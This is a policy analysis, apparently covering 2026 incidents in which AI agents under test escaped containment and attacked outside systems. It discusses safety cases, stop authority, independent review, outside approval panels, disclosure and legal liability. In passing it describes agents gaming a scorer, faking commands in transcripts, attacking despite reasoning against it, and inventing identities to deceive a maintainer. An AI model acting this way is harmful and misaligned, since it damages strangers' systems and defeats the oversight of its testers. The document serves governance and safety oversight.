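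OpenAI has started to fill this gap outside its formal frameworks. Control Room requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent, including evaluations. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the job is safe enough to run. This is the closest thing to an authorisation that any of the three has described, because a test with no approved case should not be able to start.

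OpenAI has not made public who approves the case for a test, but the guidelines it issued on 29 September name reviewers for training runs. Several senior people examine the safety case, among them a research head, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each can veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. However, the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, and OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star". At least as many people should be able to veto a hacking test with the filters off as can veto a training run.

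The board committee's role in July was to oversee the investigation. OpenAI (2026) wrote at the time that it was briefing the committee regularly on the new controls and would take the completed review to the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. Bodies like these can set rules beforehand and examine decisions afterwards, but they cannot halt a run at short notice. A company that gives authority only to such bodies therefore leaves the power to stop a run with whoever is on call.

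### Research teams or a separate function

A developer can leave decisions about a test to the researchers who run it, or give those decisions to a safety or security team that has no stake in the result.

Researchers can tell an expected scan from a strange one in their own test, and they know which tasks are broken and how a model behaved last week. They are also best placed to make the test safer, and they may put less effort into that if another department approves it. OpenAI's September guidelines similarly make the senior leaders in charge of a training run responsible for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI wants this to count in their performance reviews.

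The July incident gives some support to this side. The people who saw no need to stop the test on 27 June were on-call responders, and OpenAI's security team carried out the repairs that preceded the restart. Their job was to deal with compromised systems, which they did. They apparently did not find it alarming in itself that agents were cooperating without permission, though a specialist in model behaviour might have seen this at once. OpenAI now says that incidents like this don't fit neatly into either safety or security. A separate function needs people from both fields to avoid repeating the mistake.

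The argument against giving researchers this authority is that they want the result. Stopping a test immediately loses them time and computing power, while the harm it might prevent is uncertain and falls on someone else. A conscientious researcher can feel that pressure without ever deciding to put strangers' systems at risk. OpenAI says its slowdown after the incident came at "great cost" to frontier research, which someone had to be willing to accept.

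Researchers also see only their own tests. The warnings at OpenAI came from a team observing agents in training, an alert about ExploitGym and a failed software library. Each had an innocent explanation on its own. Only someone who received all three reports could have recognised that they described the same behaviour, and research teams have little reason to send each other incident reports.

OpenAI's engineers built Control Room, their off switch, into the central software that runs the models because research code is scattered across many teams and changes all the time, which makes it a poor place for a critical safeguard. Letting each team set its own threshold for stopping a test poses a similar problem. Teams also change, each has its own habits and deadlines, and the least cautious one would determine how safe the company's tests are.

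Staff in a separate function still answer to the same executives, who can overrule them if a result is urgent enough, so the decision is not independent of the company. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the leadership, which decides. A veto is stronger than a recommendation because anyone who ignores it must do so openly.

A developer does not have to give the powers to approve, stop and restart a test to the same group, because each power has different requirements. The researchers know the test, so they should write the safety case and be accountable for its accuracy. A separate function should approve any test that combines reduced safeguards with a new model or a route to the internet, and can leave routine tests to standing rules. After a security incident, it should also control the restart of any test, and require both a repaired system and an explanation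 of the agents' behaviour. On 7 July, OpenAI had repaired the system but did not have an explanation of the agents' behaviour.

Everyone who can see a test, including the monitor, should be able to stop it. The risk is that a company running thousands of tests would stop them constantly and staff would learn to ignore the alerts. The size of this risk depends on how many alerts are false, which is one reason it would be useful for OpenAI to publish its figures from Control Room. A developer can also make false alarms less disruptive by designing tests that can resume where they left off after a short pause.

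The people on call also need some protection. An engineer who mistakenly halts an expensive run has to explain the delay, while one who lets it continue will usually hear no more about it, since most alerts lead to nothing. If performance reviews count safety, they should treat a mistaken stop made in good faith as part of the job.

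## Independent review before and after a test

Even a safety team with a veto works for the company that wants the result. An independent reviewer did not run the test, does not answer to those who did, and has enough access to reach their own conclusions. After the incidents of 2026, developers and AISI turned mainly to METR for reviews. In some cases METR worked with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. Those reviews began after agents had reached strangers' systems. In medicine and biology, a committee must approve some experiments before they start, and the same could apply to the most dangerous AI tests.

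### What makes a review independent

Almost any review can be called "independent", so it helps to ask who pays for it, who chooses the questions, what the reviewer may see, who may redact the report, who may publish it, and what happens after a bad finding.

A reviewer who depends on a client's fees has a reason to please the client. Free access to models and computing creates a milder dependence, since the client can withdraw it. Restrictions on which questions a reviewer may study can matter more than payment. An honest, unpaid reviewer who is allowed to study only what the agents did cannot report on the people who let the test continue. Limits on access are harder for readers to judge, because even the reviewers may not know what the company has withheld.

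The power to redact a report is separate from the power to control its publication. A company that cannot block a report may still be able to remove the evidence for its conclusions. Even without a right to redact, it may be able to delay the report until interest has faded. The consequences of a bad finding also vary, since it might force a developer to stop testing or only embarrass it briefly.

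A review can be strong on one of these and weak on another, as the first big one of 2026 was.

### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work at OpenAI's offices between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They took no fee but used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI.

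OpenAI set the period under investigation at 26 June to 13 July. Fortune reported it as 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts did date from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, mostly about the agents' instructions, actions, reasoning and cooperation. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the behaviour. Everything else was out of scope, including OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. So the alert of 27 June fell within the period, but the reviewers had no mandate to examine why OpenAI let the test continue.

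Within those limits, Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In its own summary, OpenAI called agents looking up solutions online a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring software worked so that they could fool it. Many already had a way to produce the right flag, but wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. Testers who accept OpenAI's explanation will hide the answers better, while those who accept the reviewers' conclusion will also protect the scorer and the logs.

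The reviewers also had to work out how much of the agents' activity they could see. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a broader set of 1,196, which partly overlapped with the first. The reviewers then tried to trace a random sample of 100 messages from the board to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. If a company that wanted to hide something had refused the second and third visits, the reviewers could only have complained.

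The review had other gaps. The reviewers could not run the research prototype that drove the attack, and OpenAI had also barred its own researchers from using it. They therefore could not do the kind of replay from which Anthropic and AISI learned so much about Mythos 5. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident, did much of the analysis. Wijk and colleagues found mistakes in its work and expect that they missed others. The records were also open to doubt because more than 7% of the transcripts contained commands that agents had faked, although every fake they found was small and easy to spot.

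OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. The reviewers' private report had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed the reviewers to publish 30, and they paraphrased some of the rest. The reviewers also won the right to describe the terms of the review and to state whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed explanation, which it had not.

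Wijk and colleagues admit in a footnote that they worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. This worry affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. No contract term could have removed that pressure, because OpenAI was free not to invite them.

The review provides strong evidence about the agents but almost none about OpenAI's decisions. A month earlier, METR had asked for more than this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases of agents misbehaving and wanted outsiders to lead or check the investigation of the worst ones, run the models involved and analyse their training data.

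### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic offered METR better terms. The agreement Anthropic announced in September lets METR investigate all four incidents at Irregular, read transcripts from outside the period when they occurred, and interview staff, who are free to share confidential information. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as long as METR thinks it needs, but both sides must agree to any extension.

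METR's list of publications had no results from this investigation by 5 November, but the list leaves out some of its reports. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that a report on Anthropic that METR published that day is separate from METR's inquiry into the hacking incidents.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees offices, company hardware and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish its assessments without prior approval.

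| Question | Review of the OpenAI incident | METR's October terms at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | METR takes no fee; OpenAI supplies computing | METR takes no fee; Anthropic supplies offices and hardware |
| Who chooses the questions? | Both sides agreed on seven; OpenAI set the dates | METR may assess risks, incidents and safety practices |
| What may the reviewers see? | The records that OpenAI supplies | Internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
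| Who may redact? | OpenAI, for anything not public | Anthropic, within narrow categories; METR may object in public |
| Who may publish? | The reviewers, after OpenAI's redactions | METR, after Anthropic's redactions |
| Who acts on a bad finding? | OpenAI | Anthropic |

The last row is the same for both companies. METR can embarrass Anthropic, but Anthropic has not said METR has the right to stop a test or require a fix.

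Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for reviewers, and METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. If Anthropic publishes a favourable review from that tier, readers cannot know whether an unfavourable one would have appeared. Anthropic has said it may expand SecureBio's rights later.

The companies also choose who reviews them. Anthropic is in talks with Hugging Face, among others. Hugging Face has an unusually good reason to ask hard questions about containment, because another developer's agents have already attacked it, but it would still be a reviewer that Anthropic chose.

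### What happens after a bad review

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. These reviews are the best evidence so far of what a developer does when a reviewer disagrees.

In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, and then reviewed a revised draft. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk of models automating AI research. METR again reviewed planned changes and expected Anthropic to add them to the public version. In both cases, METR's criticism led Anthropic to improve its written argument.

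METR's more detailed review of 20 October covered the section of Anthropic's August report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Misalignment means a model acting against its developer's intentions. Anthropic argued that as of July the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and not because of their training or the company's safeguards. METR judged that the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version suggested to METR that the company's monitoring was weaker than readers of that version would think.

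METR published two more reports on 5 November, one after about 11 weeks of access to internal data. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that the August report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic's redactions limited the detail METR could give, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

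Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The second reason is serious, but it is a problem for independent review because it gets stronger as the findings get more alarming. Letting another trusted body read the full version would ease the problem, but Anthropic would have to agree or be compelled to allow it.

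A reviewer who checks a company's argument also can't correct for an incident that the company has missed. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, and nobody at Anthropic or METR knew about it when METR was examining Anthropic's case about the model in March.

METR's planned review of the July test would mean examining AISI, one of its funders. This conflict of interest may be small, because METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August and could probably manage without any one government grant. The review should still disclose it. METR had not listed any such review by 5 November.

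### The access that outside testers need

The same problems arise when outsiders test a model instead of investigating an incident. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into use of the model, information about it, and time.

With "black-box" access, a tester can give the model instructions and read its output, sometimes including its written reasoning. "Grey-box" access adds some of the numbers behind the output, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. "White-box" access gives the tester the whole model, including the ability to retrain it. Testers can receive anything from almost no information to the company's own test results and the details of its safeguards. They can have anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days. AISI and Apollo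 Research, another outside tester, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Charnock and colleagues combine these into three levels and suggest when each might suit.

| Level | Model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

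They expect deeper access to reduce the risk of missing a dangerous ability or exaggerating one. They also believe their access levels match the different standards of "appropriate" access in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which does not define the word.

Developers have two main reasons to resist outside review. Reviewers might leak secrets or misuse the model, and supporting them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues answer that other industries manage this with confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts that expire automatically, supervised reading rooms and a single member of staff who handles reviewers' requests. They think such measures would probably be enough. That is plausible for documents, but models pose a further danger. In the incidents at Irregular, the tester behaved properly but the model still got out through the tester's network. A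 confidentiality agreement does not prevent that, so a tester who gets deeper access also needs better containment.

The levels also show how unusual the OpenAI review was. The reviewers had plenty of the prototype's written reasoning but could not query the prototype itself, which even AL1 would allow. The comparison is loose because the levels are meant for tests before release. Still, a developer that has shut down a dangerous model for good reasons could offer supervised replays on sealed machines.

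### How committees approve hazardous research

Medical researchers in the United States have needed advance approval for decades. Under the Common Rule, the main federal regulation on research with human subjects, an institutional review board must approve most studies before they begin. Each board has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. Members must not review studies in which they have a conflicting interest. Britain's equivalents are called research ethics committees.

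An institutional review board for research on people checks that the researchers have kept the risks low, that the benefits justify the remaining risks and, in most cases, that participants will give informed consent. It can require changes to a study, reject it, or suspend it later, and the institution's managers cannot overrule a rejection. No AI developer has given an outside body comparable power over a capability test.

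However, these boards exist to protect people who take part in research. The outsiders affected by a capability test are more like bystanders, whom the Common Rule largely does not cover. Under the rule, boards should not even count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces.

Institutional biosafety committees are a closer match, because a microbe can leave a laboratory much as an agent can leave a sandbox. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, requires such a committee wherever it funds work with recombinant or synthetic genetic material. The committee must have at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution who represent the surrounding community. It examines the organism, the planned experiment, the containment level, the building and the staff's training.

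The NIH rules save effort by sorting experiments according to risk. Some need no review. For others, researchers notify the committee when they begin. Riskier work needs the committee's approval first. A few kinds of experiment also need the NIH's approval, such as deliberately making a microbe resistant to a drug that doctors rely on to treat it.

American policy on the most dangerous pathogens has been changing. A White House policy of May 2024 was to require both the institution and the government department funding the work to approve an assessment of risks and benefits, and a plan to reduce the risks, before anyone began an experiment likely to make a potential pandemic pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order to pause federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function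 research until a new policy was ready. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order gave officials 120 days to revise or replace the 2024 policy, a deadline they missed. It made stopping the default while the rules were unsettled, the reverse of what happened to AISI's internet connection.

All of this depends heavily on federal money. A private laboratory that takes none can avoid much of it, and the leading AI developers are private companies.

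### Slow, or too close to the institution

Researchers have long complained that review boards delay harmless research. In the best-known case, hospitals in Michigan sharply reduced catheter infections by using a short checklist. In 2007, a federal office objected that the researchers studying the results had not obtained proper ethics review, and data collection stopped. The delay protected hardly anybody, because the checklist was ordinary good practice. The office changed its position early the next year.

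Others think the committees are too lenient. Most members of a biosafety committee work for the institution whose grants depend on the experiments, and they may later need a colleague's vote for their own projects. Until June 2025, the NIH did not require institutions to post the committees' minutes online, so outsiders had to ask for them.

Commercial review boards have a more direct conflict of interest, since they earn fees from the companies whose studies they judge. In 2009, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, revealed that it had sent several of them a plan to test a fictitious surgical product. Two boards rejected the plan, but a third, Coast IRB, approved it unanimously despite meeting the formal requirements for a board.

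A committee can be both too slow to approve safe work and too quick to approve dangerous work because it focuses on the paperwork instead of the hazard.

### The case for outside approval of AI tests

The argument for requiring an outsider's approval before the riskiest capability tests has four premises:

1. Strangers bear much of the risk, without having agreed to it.
2. The tester gains from running the test.
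3. Some of the harm may be impossible to undo.
4. An outsider could spot a flaw that the tester has missed.

If all four are true of a test, the tester should not be the only one to decide whether it runs.

The incidents of 2026 support the first premise, but strangers also bear the risk of models that nobody has tested. If a reviewer refuses a test, the developer could remain ignorant of what its model can do. A release can wait until the test is done, but a long delay still leaves the public at risk if staff already use the model internally or anybody can download its weights. However, a reviewer will rarely have to choose between the test as planned and no test. In July, AISI could have measured most of what it wanted with a short list of permitted websites, and an outside reviewer could have approved the test on that condition.

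The second premise can be true even if everyone acts in good faith, because each party benefits from testing. Irregular earns fees, a developer gets closer to a release, and AISI gets results while ministers still want them. Testers reply that an incident would also hurt them badly, which gives them a strong reason to be careful. They also say that a committee would add weeks to work their customers expect within days.

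Incidents cause delay too. AISI's highest-risk hacking tests stopped for about nine weeks. If an outside review takes one week, it would have to prevent a nine-week stoppage in at least one campaign out of nine to save the tester as much time as it takes. Few campaigns are that dangerous, so a tester that considers only its own schedule would usually be right to object. The case for review therefore has to rest on preventing harm to other people, and it holds only if the rule exempts the great majority of tests.

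The evidence on the third premise is mixed so far. Hugging Face could cancel its stolen credentials, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm. But nobody can take back data that an agent has copied to an unknown place, and Opus 4.7 deleted records belonging to a real company. A review afterwards can improve the next test, but it doesn't restore what was lost. The premise matters little when a test runs on properly sealed machines, because the worst likely outcome is a week of wasted work.

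The fourth premise is the one evidence can settle, and the evidence is fairly good. Someone checking Irregular's machines from the inside would have found the open connection in minutes. An outsider would very probably have asked why AISI had no live monitoring on an open network. At OpenAI, an outsider might not have found the unknown flaw in the package library, but could have asked why hundreds of agents that were supposed to work alone could all write to that library.

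METR has shown that outsiders can find weaknesses in AI companies' safeguards. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which METR reported in March. In October it reported a similar result from a three-week exercise at OpenAI by one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, which was a useful check on monitoring that OpenAI had strengthened since July. But the exercise reported in March did not help secure the tests at Irregular, where the connection stayed open for months afterwards. Reviewers find flaws in the systems they examine, so whoever sets a review's scope has to include the machines that the test will use.

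Such reviewers are scarce. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If every developer needed its approval, METR would either delay tests or review them less thoroughly. But checking whether a network is sealed doesn't require the rare skills needed to judge whether a model is secretly misaligned. Penetration testers and the people who oversee security tests of banks could do much of that work, with advice from a specialist in model behaviour.

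Developers can also object that a reviewer would learn their secrets. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using publicly available models in one and probed METR's systems in the other, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either. However, reviewing containment requires less secret material than testing a model. The reviewer needs the network plan, the instructions, the monitoring arrangements and an honest account of what the model has done before, but not the model's weights or architecture. The material the reviewer does need would still help an attacker, so the reviewer should read it on the developer's premises and keep no copy.

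False reassurance is probably the hardest problem for any review scheme to avoid. Staff may relax once a panel has signed, and the panel may assume that staff have checked the details. Approval must therefore not shift responsibility. In the Heron 4 test, Ruth Hallam would still accept the remaining risk under her own name, and the panel would answer only for the quality of its check. Somebody could also test the panel, as the Government Accountability Office tested the review boards, by occasionally sending it a deliberately flawed plan and publishing how often it notices.

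### Which tests would need approval

The argument holds only for tests that combine reduced safeguards, a model more capable than any the tester has handled before, and a route to systems outside the test. A route through a shared service, such as OpenAI's package library, should count. The NIH's way of sorting experiments suggests how to treat other tests.

| Test | What the tester would need |
|---|---|
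| A familiar model in a sealed environment of a standard type | Approval inside the organisation, with records kept for later audit |
| A new model with its filters off, in a sealed environment | The same, plus notice to an outside panel and proof from inside the network that it has no way out |
| A new model with its filters off and any route to outside systems | The panel's approval before the first run |

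AISI's July test and OpenAI's would both have needed approval under this scheme. The tests at Irregular would not have, because neither company knew that the network was open. Only the proof required in the middle row would have exposed the mistake, so a notice without evidence would be of little use.

None of the organisations involved in the 2026 incidents has said that an outside body had to approve its test, and no trial of such approval for capability tests seems to be public. The closest precedent in AI research is at Stanford University, where applicants for certain AI grants have had to explain since 2020 how their project might harm society and what they will do about it. They receive the money only after a panel from several disciplines has reviewed the answer. The panel considered 41 proposals in its first year. It looks at the wider effects of research, which ethics boards leave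 out, and does not inspect networks, but it shows that AI researchers can work with a review before they receive funding.

OpenAI's safety cases and AISI's new rule on internet access would give an outside panel most of the documents it needs. Either organisation could try such a panel on its next few open-network tests, with a fixed deadline of perhaps five working days for each decision. If the panel missed the deadline, the tester could go ahead on a sealed network and postpone using the open connection.

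## What is owed to outsiders whom a test affects

A panel can reduce the chance that a dangerous test affects outsiders, but some tests will still affect them. Whoever ran the test then has a duty to tell the people affected, tell the public and remedy the harm. In 2026, developers and AISI made these disclosures at very different speeds. They did much less to remedy the harm, and the law gives outsiders little power to demand that they do.

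### Telling the people affected

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was being tested, though apparently not on hacking. In a statement quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, OpenAI said its models were looking up answers to questions about Australia "during an internal evaluation". The agent's task was to research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), it ran without the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have. It tried and failed to get private data from another health agency, then got into the Medicare portal and took public and non-public files. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

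The table compares the Medicare breach with the other incidents. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives 11 August as the date OpenAI discovered the breach.

| Who was affected | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI's agent) | 18 June | 11 August, by OpenAI | 10 September | 24 September, by the Australian government |
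| Three organisations (Anthropic's models) | From April | 24 July, by Anthropic | 27 July, though one had still not been reached by 30 July | 30 July |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI's agents) | 11 to 13 July | By 16 July, by Hugging Face; OpenAI traced it to its own agents around 20 July | Around 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face; 21 July, by OpenAI |
| GitHub users (AISI's agents) | 25 to 28 July | 28 July, by AISI | By 4 August | 4 August |

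OpenAI told Australia about the breach 84 days after it happened, having known about it for the last 30. It told ITPro that it had spent those 30 days "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, because OpenAI was reviewing billions of runs and a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But Services Australia, which runs the portal, confirmed the weakness within five days of hearing about it, so the agency could have done much of the validating itself. Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, compared with OpenAI's 30. OpenAI later accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

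The way OpenAI gave notice caused further delay. It emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone read the message. Information Age reports that the news took nine days to get from the inbox to the prime minister's office. A researcher can reasonably report a flaw to a public inbox, but a company whose own agent has been inside the system should keep telephoning until it reaches a responsible person.

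Telling victims about an attack matters most when they have not detected it. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected the intrusions, so they had no reason to replace the stolen credentials or check what the model had changed. Hugging Face had already contained its attack and mainly needed to know who was behind it. The maintainer whom AISI's agent tried to deceive was between these cases. They had rejected the malicious code but may not have known that an AI had invented the people pressing for it.

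Testers also have to decide whether to notify only the services affected or to make sure that the individual people affected are told too. In July, OpenAI wrote that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face attack, and that it would notify the services' owners. The account holders then depend on each service to tell them. AISI made sure that the individual users its agents had contacted were told. Anthropic told PyPI, the public software library where Mythos 5 had published its malicious package, but its July post does not mention telling the owners of the other 14 systems that ran the package.

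### Telling the public

Publication helps people a test has not yet affected. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's review. Without that review, the connection at Irregular could easily have stayed open longer.

OpenAI published its July findings while its investigation was still running, and called them preliminary. With Australia a few weeks later, it held back its findings until it had a fuller account. One difference is that Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and, as *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* recounts, reported it to law enforcement, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent in July. In August, by contrast, nobody outside the company knew there was anything to ask about.

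It is usually best to tell the victim first, allow a short time for repairs, and then publish. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready, which could have drawn other attackers to the portal. But publication should not wait indefinitely for a victim who cannot be found. Anthropic published while it was still trying to reach the third organisation, and left out the names of all three to protect them.

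How much the public learns still depends on the developer. California's attorney general says OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are cases the company reported itself, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that OpenAI has also said its agents affected dozens of third parties. Without a common definition of an incident, outsiders cannot compare OpenAI's record with another developer's.

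OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament in October that they could currently choose whether to notify victims. Both said they would welcome a legal duty to do so, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

### Making good the harm

So far, testers have mostly offered help. After its agents attacked Hugging Face with their safety filters off, OpenAI joined the company's forensic investigation and gave it access to a programme that lets approved defenders use OpenAI's models for security work. Hugging Face needed that access. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that Hugging Face had tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters wrongly flagged its investigators as attackers.

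AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left behind, and Anthropic worked with the two organisations it had reached to repair the damage. OpenAI apologised to Australia and promised a task force to help prevent future attacks, according to AAP's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

In each case the organisation that caused the harm chose the remedy. A victim may have paid for outside investigators, lost days of staff time or permanently lost records, and access to a developer's models does not repay that money or restore the lost time or records. None of the testers has announced a payment. By early December 2026, no affected outsider appeared to have publicly sued or settled. The Record asked the British government whether anyone affected by AISI's test was considering legal action, but got no immediate reply.

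A victim may choose not to sue because a lawsuit is expensive, would make its weak security public, and could damage its relationship with a company it works with. In OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive thanked OpenAI for its collaboration. The law is also poorly suited to these incidents, even for a victim that does want to sue.

### Why computer-crime law fits badly

Mishcon de Reya thinks a person who did what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face would probably have broken American computer-crime law. But it is hard to find a person who had the required state of mind. In Britain, someone commits the basic hacking offence only if they intend to secure unauthorised access, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended that. Mishcon de Reya therefore sees a possible gap in the law where an organisation releases a dangerous system through negligence or recklessness. Section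 3 of the Computer Misuse Act covers recklessness about impairing a computer, but only when the person knows that the act is unauthorised, which staff cannot know if they are unaware that their agent has left the test.

The American statute repeatedly refers to acts done "knowingly" or "intentionally". Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), thinks it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the company that built it. But Michael Zweiback, who once led a federal cybercrime section in Los Angeles, believes that prosecutors have statutes they could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and that they would have to decide whether to make an example of it.

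A company can commit a crime through its employees, but Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that this depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees. "Scienter" is the legal term for a guilty state of mind. Prosecutors also cannot easily treat staff as accomplices of an AI agent. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, notes that helping a crime means taking part deliberately, so carelessness is not enough.

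An engineer who sees an agent inside a stranger's database and lets the run continue for the sake of the result is much closer to having the necessary intent than one who does not know. A law that punishes only intent therefore does little to encourage monitoring, because testers can avoid incriminating knowledge by not watching their runs.

Some lawyers think courts could get around the problem. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that legal intent has never been simply a description of someone's mental state, since courts routinely infer it from conduct or attribute it to an organisation. An online essay, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, goes further and would treat OpenAI as if the company itself had hacked Hugging Face. Under its proposal, where an offence requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it.

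That question would be easier to answer in some cases than others. One of OpenAI's agents reasoned that it should not attack Hugging Face's real systems and then attacked them, which is fairly good evidence. But Mythos 5 tended to persuade itself that its targets were simulated. Under the essay's rule, that self-deception might give its developer a defence, while the developer of a model that reasoned honestly and attacked anyway would not have that defence.

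Australia is considering a simpler approach. A government review recommended looking at a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it developed caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, as saying no one should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". As described, the offence covers only developers, so in a case like AISI's it would apply to Anthropic, which built the model, but not to the tester that left the network open.

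No prosecution over any of these incidents has become public. The FBI had announced no investigation by late September, when its director suggested that it would concentrate on people who build models to commit crimes. Several Australian experts called for charges in the Medicare case, as Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reports. But in November, the Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime in the case and had not opened a criminal investigation. The victim was a government agency, so the government could have made that report itself.

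### Negligence and foreseeable harm

To succeed in a negligence claim, the victim broadly has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused damage of a foreseeable kind. The victim does not have to show that the defendant intended the damage.

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack "unprecedented", so it might argue that the attack was not foreseeable. That argument gets weaker with each incident. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Mishcon de Reya wrote that the next organisation would find it harder to claim it could not have foreseen such an incident. AISI's agents began acting outside their test two days later. A defendant's own knowledge also counts, and a team at OpenAI had seen agents reaching the internet in May. Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not its exact course. It would be enough that AISI could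 have foreseen that a hacking agent on an open network might attack somebody, even if it could not have predicted that the agent would invent false identities.

On reasonable care, American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A defendant is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, *B*, is less than the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

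*B* < *P* × *L*

Suppose checking whether a connection is open takes $200 of an engineer's time. If there is a one in 20 chance that it is open, and an open connection does $50,000 of damage to strangers on average, skipping the check creates an expected loss of $2,500. On these invented figures, skipping it is clearly careless.

Under the formula, Irregular's failure to test its connection is hard to defend. OpenAI has a better defence for the first escape, because its agents used a previously unknown flaw in the package library, and looking for such flaws is expensive. Its restart on 7 July is harder to defend, because waiting a few more days would have been a small burden.

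Damage is often the hardest part of a negligence claim. British and American courts are reluctant to award compensation in such claims for purely financial loss, meaning money lost without injury to a person or damage to property. Much of a hacking victim's loss is of this kind. The maintainer in AISI's test may have suffered no loss that a court could value in money.

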